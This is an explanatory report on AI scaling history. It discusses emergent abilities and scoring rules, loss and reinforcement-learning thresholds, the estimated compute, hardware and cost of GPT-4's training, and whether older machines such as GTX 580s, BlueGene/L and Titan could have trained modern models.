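From the first row to the second, the model gains three correct tokens per answer, but its exact score rises by only 11 points. From the second row to the last row, it gains fewer than two tokens, but the score rises by 71 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would most likely score zero and appear to have no ability. The formula may also explain why GPT-3 mastered three-digit sums at a smaller size than longer ones.

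Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent, but the formula predicted the pattern they found. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, the scores jumped. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, the scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the exact answer.

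Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem even though the answer is only one token. The model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so that probability could rise from 5 to 24 per cent without changing the score, as long as another option stayed ahead. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent of them appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. They also point out that researchers had about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families to look through, so some combinations would probably show a jump by chance. They claim that some reported cases come from how researchers analysed the results, not that emergent abilities are impossible.

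Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that users often need the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has little use for 37, even if a graded score would give that answer some credit. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any measure could. Changing the score also didn't always remove the jump, since the loss itself had a sharp bend when models converted text from the phonetic alphabet.

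A researcher with small models and a graded score could have seen arithmetic improving well before any model was reliable, so the jumps don't show that early experiments would have looked hopeless. A customer would still have had to wait for a reliable model, and longer for one that could give long answers. By the same formula, to get half its answers completely right, a model needs a per-token accuracy of about 93 per cent for ten-token answers, 99.3 per cent for 100 tokens and 99.93 per cent for 1,000. This applies much more to sums and computer code than to letters or stories, where many different wordings will do.

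### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, related models' abilities to their loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted test scores against loss, all three models followed the same curve, so a small model did as well as a large one if it had trained long enough to reach the same loss.

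On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

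To check whether scoring had caused the bend, they repeated the two exams with graded scores. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold. The Brier score, a measure of squared error in the probabilities where lower is better, did improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without knowing any more answers. On questions with four options, a model that stops putting all the probability on one random option and instead gives each option 25 per cent improves its average score from 1.5 to 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

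Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under a smoother measure, the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement may therefore have come from less confident guessing. Their objection works well for arithmetic, where the answer has several tokens, but Du and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't explain the exam scores. Those results are evidence for a real threshold, although they come mainly from models trained on one collection of text.

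The value of 2.2 applies only to that text and that way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't be converted into FLOP with the Chinchilla formula. But any method that reaches the required loss with less compute lowers the threshold in FLOP. Training a smaller GPT-3 on more text, as the corrected Chinchilla formula recommends, would alone have cut the MMLU figure in Wei and colleagues' list by about 40 per cent. As Du and colleagues note, Meta's LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, thanks to more training text and better filtering. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has continued to fall since.

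Someone in 2015 who knew the methods of 2023 would therefore have faced a lower threshold than the builders of GPT-3. Someone using LSTMs would probably have faced a much higher one, though this is less certain because Du and colleagues studied only transformers. An LSTM with the same average loss as a transformer could still be worse at using information from far back in the text, and so worse at some tasks.

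The loss threshold can also change with the mix of training text. Loss is averaged over all the text, a lot of which has nothing to do with mathematics, so a model trained on enough arithmetic could become good at it while its overall loss was still high.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to forecast when an ability will appear. The researchers gave existing models extra training on one task, such as GSM8K, and found that scores began to rise in weaker models than they did without it. The size of this shift depended on the amount of extra training data. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extrapolated to no extra training, which gave an estimate of how good a future model would have to be to do the task from a few examples in its prompt. A laboratory could use this method before paying to train a larger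 model.

Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares models from the public Pythia family that started training with different random values. At the smaller sizes, some models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers and others of the same size never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it. Larger models also learned earlier on average, but the time varied between runs. In this case, scale raised the chance of success, but there was no sharp size threshold. Since developers usually train only one large model of each size, part of a reported jump could be luck. That is more likely for a single narrow task than for an average over 57 exam subjects.

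*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that the point in a training run when an ability appears is predictable, at least for small models. The ability it studied was induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. After seeing "A B", the model predicts B the next time it sees A. To do this, a transformer first develops a component of its attention that looks back to the previous token. Across 30 transformers with identical settings, the order in which they formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (the rank correlation was 0.977). The component typically formed 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run.

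The researchers also designed an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful for a reason other than induction. The component formed in all ten runs where the model had no way to learn induction, so on its own it gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave none. This approach requires researchers to know how the model performs a task internally, which they don't know for most tasks customers care about. It also gives its warning after training has begun, so it would have been little help to a company deciding in 2019 whether to pay for GPT-3.

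### Reinforcement learning and the base model

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may have a threshold of its own. A model that has already trained on ordinary text, called the base model, writes several answers to a problem. A program checks the final result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. A model that solves a problem with probability p will succeed at least once in k attempts with probability:

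1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is about 48 per cent when p is 2 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent when p is 0.01 per cent. More attempts can make up for a weak model, but the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/p.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives this as one reason to think that reinforcement learning works very badly, or not at all, below a certain scale. It also mentions research in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale but calls the evidence suggestive. A clean experiment would be difficult because many earlier choices about data and training affect the result. The main benefit of reinforcement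 learning may also be better performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, which Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure.

The best direct test so far suggests that the minimum can be very low. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text and tried reinforcement learning on copies saved at different stages. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2 per cent of GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 per cent. By the 6ND rule, training on those 4 billion tokens took about 2.4e19 FLOP, not counting the reinforcement learning. That is close to the published figure for the big translation transformer of 2017 and about a thirteen-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The method was unreliable at this stage, since some runs that started from models with 4 to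 10 billion tokens of training failed to improve, and the 18 per cent figure excludes these runs.

The early models gained less on harder competition problems. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text took four times the original training compute and raised scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to the smaller model's training took only 1.2 times the original compute and made that gain much larger. The base model's success rate over several attempts was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

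Other experiments also suggest that the success rate matters more than size. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter video model that solved almost no mazes. Reinforcement learning alone gave poor results, so the researchers first had to train it on correct examples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, got an average of 9 per cent of answers exactly right with a search tool before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 27 and 31 per cent, depending on the reward. The model may have needed far more training compute than its size suggests, since the earlier Qwen3-1.7B took more compute to train than GPT-3.

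The search experiment also bears on the argument about scoring. Giving partial credit produced better results than rewarding only exact answers, even when the researchers judged the final model by exact answers alone. They tested one model with three random starts and did not establish the cause. Partial credit may help because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, giving the model useful feedback earlier. If so, any threshold for this method depends partly on how researchers design the reward.

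Extra attempts may not help every weak model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a wrong line of reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. If the base model chooses the correct step too rarely, training can reinforce the wrong one and get stuck there. This is a true threshold in the quality of the base model, which depends on its training text as well as its compute.

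These results make it unlikely that a shortage of training compute ruled out the method for school maths before 2020. GPT-2 took roughly 40 times as much compute to train as Bansal and colleagues' earliest successful model. A group in 2019 would also have needed the right training text and a reason to try the method, and later work helped Bansal and colleagues with both. Even if a group had met those needs, a model that solves 18 per cent of school maths problems shows that the method works but is not worth paying for.

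## The hardware that trained GPT-4

Training GPT-4 required a new supercomputer, which Microsoft built for OpenAI and delivered in 2022. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and many people were willing to pay for it. GPT-4 solved 92 per cent of the GSM8K maths problems, although OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in the model's training text. It also passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of candidates.

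### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then on human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its dataset, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. The report's charts of smaller training runs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't work out the total from them.

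OpenAI said it trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. In its launch announcement, quoted by TechPowerUp (2023), OpenAI said it had designed a supercomputer with Microsoft, rebuilt its training software over two years, and trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run. Bloomberg reported in March 2023, in a story carried by TechCentral, that Microsoft had linked tens of thousands of Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for OpenAI.

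More detailed figures came from leaks. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a paid report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which it said drew on many sources. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the report's contents soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin. The report's number of experts differed from Hotz's, but its total parameter count was almost the same.

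### Two ways to reach 2e25 FLOP

One method uses the size of the model and the amount of text. According to *GPT-4’s details are leaked*, a widely copied summary of the SemiAnalysis report, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and another 55 billion parameters that every token uses. That makes about 1.8 trillion in total. Each token passes through only two experts, so it uses about 280 billion. The model trained on 13 trillion tokens, including repeats, since OpenAI went through its ordinary text twice and its computer code four times. The 6ND rule then gives:

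6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The other method uses the hardware. The same summary gives 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation. An A100 has a rated speed of 312 TFLOP/s (3.12e14 FLOP/s) for the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, so with middling values:

25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP

Both calculations use figures from one leak, so their agreement does little to confirm the estimate. At full speed, 25,000 A100s could do 6.07e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74e25 in 100 days. Dividing the 2.18e25 FLOP from the first method by these totals gives 36.0 and 32.4 per cent, which are the two ends of the leaked utilisation range. Somebody probably calculated the utilisation from the model's size and the amount of text rather than measuring it separately, in which case the two methods had to agree.

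The number of chips is also uncertain. A later SemiAnalysis report, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), keeps the total of 2.15e25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but puts the number of A100s at only about 20,000, which would require a utilisation of 40 to 44 per cent. *A Really Big Computer* (Hotz, blogging as geohot, 2023) starts with 25,000 A100s and about 90 days and arrives at 3e25 FLOP, which implies about 50 per cent utilisation.

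Some evidence comes from outside the leak. Bloomberg's report supports the leaked details about the type of chip and the rough size of the cluster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters (AIwire, 2024). He was in a good position to know, but he may have been repeating the published figure. The AI company Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. If that model took at least 1e25 FLOP, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25. But Inflection may have based its percentage on the same public estimates.

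Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. It labels the estimate "low-precision" and gives no numerical range. An error of 50 per cent would not be surprising, but a tenfold error seems unlikely, because either the cluster or the length of the run would have to be very different from every public account.

### Fitting the model into memory

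A single A100 running at 33 per cent utilisation would need about 6,600 years to do 2.15e25 FLOP. It could not even start, because the model would not fit in its memory. In a common method of training with 16-bit arithmetic, every parameter takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how changing the parameter would affect the loss
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small updates
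- 8 bytes for two running averages, of the gradient and of its square, which the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) uses to set the size of each update

At 16 bytes per parameter, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 28.8 terabytes (TB). The larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes (GB), so the model needs at least 360 of them, without leaving any room for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. OpenAI may have used a more compact method. Patel and Nishball count 10.8 TB for the parameters and optimiser, or 6 bytes per parameter. That would still fill 135 A100s, or about 17 standard servers with eight A100s each.

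Using a mixture of experts makes this problem worse relative to the arithmetic, because it reduces computation without reducing the memory needed. Training a dense model of the same size, with every parameter active for every token, would have taken about 1.4e26 FLOP, more than six times as much as GPT-4 took. But the experts a token doesn't use still have to be in memory, since the next token may need them.

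### Dividing the work among 25,000 chips

There are three main ways to divide a training run among GPUs, and Patel and Nishball report that companies usually combine them.

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs trains its own copy of the model on different text. The groups add up their gradients after each batch so that every copy receives the same update. This involves the least communication, but each group must have enough memory for a full copy.

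Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer, so several GPUs can work on the same layer at once. The GPUs have to combine their partial results several times per layer, and can do little while they wait. The method is practical only over very fast links, so companies usually keep it within one server.

In pipeline parallelism, each server holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next. It needs less communication than tensor parallelism, but the last server has nothing to do until the first piece of text reaches it, and the first server runs out of work before the last one finishes. To reduce the waiting, engineers cut each batch into pieces and feed them through one after another. In a simple schedule with p stages and m pieces, the idle share of the time is:

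(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

According to the leaked figures, OpenAI used 8-way tensor parallelism and 15-way pipeline parallelism. Each copy of the model would then have occupied 120 GPUs in 15 servers, with 8 of the model's 120 layers on each. A cluster of 25,000 GPUs could hold about 208 copies.

By the 16-byte count, those 120 GPUs have too little memory, at 9.6 TB in total. According to the summary, OpenAI probably used the first stage of ZeRO, a memory-saving method that divides the optimiser's data among all the copies of the model instead of repeating it in each one. The parameters and gradients then take 60 GB on each GPU, and the optimiser's data, including the higher-precision copy of the parameters, takes less than 1 GB. That fits on the 80 GB A100 but not on the original 40 GB version. The leaked arrangement is therefore possible, which is modest evidence for it.

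The same figures may explain much of the low utilisation. By the end of training, each batch contained 60 million tokens, or about 288,000 for each copy of the model, which is around 35 texts of 8,192 tokens. Feeding them through 15 stages one text at a time would leave the GPUs idle for 14/49, or 29 per cent, of the time. Better schedules can reduce this loss, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which one it used.

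### Links between chips

Tensor parallelism is limited to small groups of GPUs because communication is much slower between servers than within one. For the H100, the A100's successor, Epoch AI gives a bandwidth of 900 GB per second for each GPU within a server of eight, and 100 GB per second between servers. The links within a server use Nvidia's NVLink, and those between servers use InfiniBand, a type of network developed for supercomputers.

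The slower network still has to carry a lot of data. In the leaked arrangement, each GPU holds the gradients for about 15 billion parameters, or 30 GB, and must combine them with those from 207 other GPUs after every batch. Nidhi Chappell, who ran the product side of Microsoft's AI supercomputing, told Microsoft's news site that this exchange must finish before the GPUs can start the next piece of work. One slow connection can therefore delay the entire cluster. If 25,000 GPUs were in separate buildings with ordinary internet connections, they would have the same rated FLOP/s but would be almost useless for this kind of training.

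### Failures during the run

A training run on this scale also has to continue despite frequent breakdowns. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have its first link failure after about 26 minutes. At the same rate, a cluster of 25,000 would have one every 105 minutes, or about 1,300 in 95 days. Memory errors, overheating and software faults add to the total. A single broken link or GPU usually takes its whole server out of the run, and repairs can take hours to days.

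Engineers deal with failures by keeping spare servers switched on and regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and the optimiser's data. After a failure, they load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Patel and Nishball say that companies typically save once every 100 updates. With GPT-4's final batch size, an update would have taken roughly 40 seconds, so the whole cluster could have had to repeat more than an hour of work after a failure. With a failure every 105 minutes, OpenAI would have lost nearly a third of its time this way. It must have saved more often, had more reliable links, or copied the missing data from other GPUs, a faster method that most leading laboratories had adopted by 2024.

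The leaked summary attributes part of the low utilisation to "an absurd number of failures", while OpenAI called the run "unprecedentedly stable", adding "for us at least!" Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI was also talking about how well it had predicted the model's performance, and the loss can fall steadily even if engineers keep replacing servers.

### What the run cost

Estimates of the cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mainly because they count different things:

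| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wear on the hardware and electricity, final run only | $40 million |
| Renting the GPUs at $1 an hour, final run only | $63 million |
| Wear on the hardware, including experiments | $90 million |
| Buying the GPUs | $400 million |
| Buying the GPUs, servers and network | $800 million |

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give the lowest figure in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. For the hardware, they count only the value it lost during the run, assuming that it loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear. If the cluster cost $800 million at the original prices and the run began two years after the A100 came out, the hardware was worth about $420 million at the start. It would lose about $35 million of that in 95 days, and electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

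The $63 million rental figure comes from the leaked summary. At $1 per GPU-hour, it pays for 25,000 GPUs for 105 days, slightly longer than the run length given in the summary. Cottier and colleagues find that estimates based on public cloud prices are about twice as high as their own on average. They think these prices overstate the real cost because large AI developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

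Epoch AI estimated the purchase at $400 million, assuming 20,000 A100s at $20,000 each. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $800 million also includes the rest of the servers and the network. They estimate that a complete A100 server costs 1.66 times as much as its GPUs, and that networking multiplies that cost by 1.23. Applying both factors to $400 million gives about $820 million, so the two estimates agree once they cover the same equipment. Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's head of cloud computing, said only that the project probably cost more than several hundred million dollars.

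None of these figures includes staff costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the development cost of GPT-4 and three other large models. At $90 million for hardware, GPT-4's total would be roughly $140 million to $190 million. The real figure could be higher. They assume that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, but OpenAI's company-wide spending in 2024 suggests a higher ratio.

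The cluster's purchase price probably matters more for timing than the cost of the run. The run used up only a small part of the cluster's value, but somebody had to commit several hundred million dollars before it could start. Patel and Wong argue that such sums are trivial for the largest technology companies, and compare them with the $16 billion a year that Meta was spending on its "Metaverse". A university or a start-up without a rich partner could not have afforded that much.

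### GPT-4 and its predecessors

| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1e21 to 2e21 | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15e23 | Nvidia V100s, in a cluster of 10,000 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 6,144 Google TPU v4s |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2e25 | 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100s |

The lower figure for GPT-2 is Dynomight's rough estimate. The higher one follows from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which treats the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as equal to the step from GPT-4 to a run of 2e29 FLOP. Microsoft's statements about the machines for GPT-3 and GPT-4, collected in Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, confirm the 10,000 V100s and the delivery of a larger system in 2022.

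GPT-4's cluster was only about six times as fast as GPT-3's, which is far less than the increase in training compute. A V100 has a rated speed of 125 TFLOP/s for this kind of arithmetic, so 10,000 of them provide 1.25e18 FLOP/s, compared with 7.8e18 for 25,000 A100s. The rest of the increase came mostly from running the machine for longer. At one-third utilisation, the whole V100 cluster could have trained GPT-3 in about nine days, and would have needed about 20 months for GPT-4. (By December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.)

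Several parts of the 2022 machine were new. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and released the 80 GB version later that year. The older V100 had at most 32 GB, so a full copy of GPT-4 would have needed at least 900 of them at 16 bytes per parameter. The network's size was newer still. Chappell said that Microsoft had connected more GPUs than the suppliers of the chips and networking equipment had tested, and that nobody knew whether the hardware would work at that scale. Microsoft also had to rearrange its server racks to prevent power cuts. Chappell told The Next Platform that any Azure customer could now rent 4,000 GPUs on one InfiniBand network, and that she didn't think this had been possible two years before.

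Engineers already used NVLink, InfiniBand and all three kinds of parallelism in 2019, and the mixture of experts dates from the early 1990s. Using a mixture of experts probably did more than any other choice to make the run affordable. A few months before GPT-4's release, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* estimated that a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and occupy 100,000 A100s for three months. That is nearly five times the leaked rental cost of GPT-4, which has almost twice as many parameters.

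Microsoft's willingness to pay was also fairly recent. Its partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. Phil Waymouth, who helped negotiate the deal, said that OpenAI wanted far larger clusters of GPUs than anyone in the industry had tried to build. He said Microsoft agreed because it was convinced that such a machine would produce new abilities it could turn into products. By the time Microsoft delivered the GPT-4 machine, GPT-3's results supported that belief.

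## Could older computers have trained the same models?

Several people have calculated whether earlier machines could have trained the language models of recent years. The arithmetic is simple:

training time in seconds = training compute / (number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Published estimates range from 41 days to a cost of many times the world's annual economic output, because they concern different models and machines and count costs differently. Utilisation is also a guess for any machine that never trained such a model. The new calculations below assume 30 per cent utilisation, slightly below the leaked range for GPT-4.

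### Graphics cards in 2012

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that did much better than earlier ones, on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards in five to six days. Epoch AI asked how large a training run the same type of card could have supported with an unlimited budget.

It used a simulator based on a model from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. For a run of a given size, the simulator uses scaling laws to calculate the shape of the language model, the amount of text and the batch size. It then tries every way of dividing the work among the cards, calculates the time the cards spend on arithmetic and on moving data, and looks for the smallest cluster that would finish in three months.

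The largest run that kept the cards reasonably busy was 1e26 FLOP. It needed 1,024 copies of the model, each split into 32 pipeline stages with 512-way tensor parallelism, or about 16.8 million cards in total. At $300 each, the cards would have cost about $5 billion.

Epoch AI described this run as the size of GPT-4, but it estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, about a fifth as much. A run of 2.1e25 FLOP would have needed about 3.5 million cards, costing just over $1 billion, about 2.6 times the $400 million that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's A100s. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* put the cost at about ten times that of modern hardware, which seems to be based on the larger run.

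Large numbers of these slow cards could work together because each one needs less data per second. In the simulation, a GTX 580 does about 1,600 operations for every byte it can exchange with other machines, while an H100 does about 9,900. This roughly sixfold advantage shrinks to about threefold because the GTX 580 uses 32-bit numbers, which take up twice as many bytes as the H100's.

Epoch AI marks several inputs as speculative: the share of its rated speed that a card could sustain (85 per cent), the minimum time for a matrix multiplication, and the network delays. The number of cards isn't very sensitive to the sustained speed. At 30 per cent of the rated speed, GPT-4 would have needed 5.7 million cards, costing $1.7 billion.

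The simulator also makes a more important assumption, that cards never fail. If each card broke down once every five years, a cluster of 3.5 million would have a failure every 45 seconds, or about one per update of GPT-4's parameters. Engineers would have needed software that could continue training as machines failed and rejoined.

The price doesn't include the roughly 440,000 computers needed to hold the cards, at eight cards each, or the network connecting them. If we apply Cottier and colleagues' ratios for A100 servers, the total doubles to about $2 billion. That is probably too low, since a host computer adds a larger percentage to the price of a $300 card than to that of a $20,000 one.

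By number alone, Nvidia made enough chips. It shipped 8.75 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2012, 11.23 million in the third (Dow, 2012, *Graphics add-in board shipments seasonally up from last quarter*) and 9.5 million in the fourth (Dow, 2013, *Graphics add-in board shipments crash from last quarter*). GPT-4 would have taken about 12 per cent of the cards shipped in those nine months, and the 1e26 run more than half. But most of these cards were cheap, and the GTX 580 was an expensive card with a large chip, so Nvidia would have had to change what its suppliers made.

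Electricity was a bigger obstacle. Nvidia rated the GTX 580 at 244 watts, so 3.5 million would draw about 850 megawatts (MW), without counting the host computers or cooling. Three months of power would have cost only about $110 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but no computing site had an 850 MW supply. Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer of 2013, needed 24 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Even xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed only about 300 MW. Spreading the cards over dozens of sites would have brought back the problem of slow links.

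The same card gives a very different answer for the first transformer. Taking the published figure of 3.3e18 FLOP for the base model, eight GTX 580s would have needed:

3.3e18 / (8 × 1.58e12 × 0.30) ≈ 870,000 seconds, or about 10 days

This is a cautious estimate, because the published figure already includes the unused capacity of Vaswani and colleagues' processors. At the same utilization, the older cards would have finished training in about three days. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1 gigabyte, so it fits on a 3-gigabyte card. Eight cards cost $2,400. The AlexNet team could have trained a transformer on its own two cards in about 40 days if the architecture had been invented by then.

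### BlueGene/L in 2005

Dynomight's calculation that BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days assumes very efficient use of the machine. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives BlueGene/L a rated speed of 367 TFLOP/s and a measured speed of 280.6 TFLOP/s on a standard benchmark. Dynomight used the measured speed, which is 76 per cent of the rated speed, and few language models train that efficiently even now.

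At 30 per cent of the rated speed, training GPT-2 would have taken 105 days. GPT-2's training compute is also uncertain. Dynomight gives four estimates, ranging from 1.9e20 to 2.5e21 FLOP, and settles on 1e21. The lowest assumes that the model saw its training text only once. With the highest, training would have taken 263 days.

BlueGene/L had 32 tebibytes of memory, according to TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title*. That is more than a thousand times the 24 gigabytes or so that training GPT-2 needs for its parameters and optimiser. Keeping the machine's 131,072 slow processor cores busy would have been harder. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, each core would have had only four tokens per update, so programmers would have had to split the model as well as the text. However, each update would have taken about 43 seconds, which leaves a lot of time for exchanging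 results.

One reason nobody did this is that BlueGene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory. But the second-fastest computer on the same list belonged to IBM's research centre, and IBM had long worked on language. MIT FutureTech points to Candide, IBM's statistical translation system, which learned from the records of the Canadian parliament. IBM's machine had a rated speed of 115 TFLOP/s and could have trained GPT-2 in about 11 months at 30 per cent utilisation. IBM therefore had both an interest in language and a big enough computer in 2005, though it would have had to stop almost everything else the machine was doing.

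### ENIAC, Titan and the price of a FLOP

MIT FutureTech estimates the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run, its figure for a current frontier model such as Claude Opus, in 1946, 2012 and 2026. For the two older machines it divides the cost of buying and powering the computer by all the work the computer could do in its lifetime:

cost per FLOP = (purchase + lifetime electricity) / (rated FLOP/s × utilisation × lifetime in seconds)

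ENIAC, the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer, cost $487,000 to build in 1946 and did about 500 operations per second. In nine years at full speed it could have done 1.4e11 operations, which an H100 does in less than a millisecond. By the formula, 1e26 FLOP on ENIACs would have cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, and a single ENIAC would have taken about 6 million billion years.

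Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, cost $97 million and had a rated speed of 2.7e16 FLOP/s. MIT FutureTech estimates that the training run would have cost $12 billion in today's money on Titan. This assumes 25 per cent utilisation, a figure it based on the advice of two AI models. The same run on H100s rented in 2026 at $1.50 an hour, with 40 per cent utilisation, would cost $105 million.

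The $12 billion spreads Titan's cost over its seven-year life. At 25 per cent utilisation, one Titan would do about 1.5e24 FLOP in that time, so the estimate pays for 67 Titans running for seven years each. Finishing in three months would require:

1e26 / (2.7e16 × 0.25 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 1,900 Titans

Buying 1,900 Titans would have cost $185 billion at the prices of the time, and running them would have drawn nearly 16 gigawatts. The cost would fall back towards $12 billion only if other customers paid to use the machines for the remaining six years and nine months. A company that rents H100s today can count on such customers, but in 2012 there was no such demand for 1,900 Titans.

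The price of 2012 hardware depends heavily on whether the buyer chooses gaming cards, such as the GTX 580, or a finished supercomputer, such as Titan. Buying Titans would have cost about 37 times as much as buying GTX 580s for the same run. The cards gave about 19 times as many FLOP/s per dollar, partly because their price excludes the rest of the computer and partly because Titan's rating is for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists need. Epoch AI's result also implies that the cards' utilisation would be about twice Titan's.

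MIT FutureTech uses its cost estimates to argue that hardware efficiency was the binding constraint for 70 years. It reports that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but dividing its ENIAC estimate of $9 billion trillion by its Titan estimate of $12 billion gives about 719 billion. It also claims that efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment in this period. Correcting the error reduces that ratio to about 1.7, which seems to undermine the argument.

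The correction may help the argument. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment grew 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 times a year afterwards, but these look like growth rates for training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before the deep learning era, which is also 1.5 times a year, and Pilz and colleagues give 4.1 times a year since 2010. Growth in training compute already includes the benefit of cheaper hardware. If the figures do describe compute, then compute and hardware efficiency both grew about 1.5 times a year until 2012, so cheaper hardware would account for all the growth in compute, and spending on a typical run would have barely changed in the 66 years to 2012.

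MIT FutureTech estimates that the cost of a FLOP fell by a factor of 114 after 2012, or about 1.4 per year, which is close to the earlier rate. Spending per training run must then have tripled every year to account for the rest of the growth in training compute. Hardware efficiency was a good guide to what researchers could do before 2012, but it can't explain the sudden acceleration afterwards. Training compute grew faster because people became willing to spend more, which they could in principle have done earlier.

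### Summit in 2019

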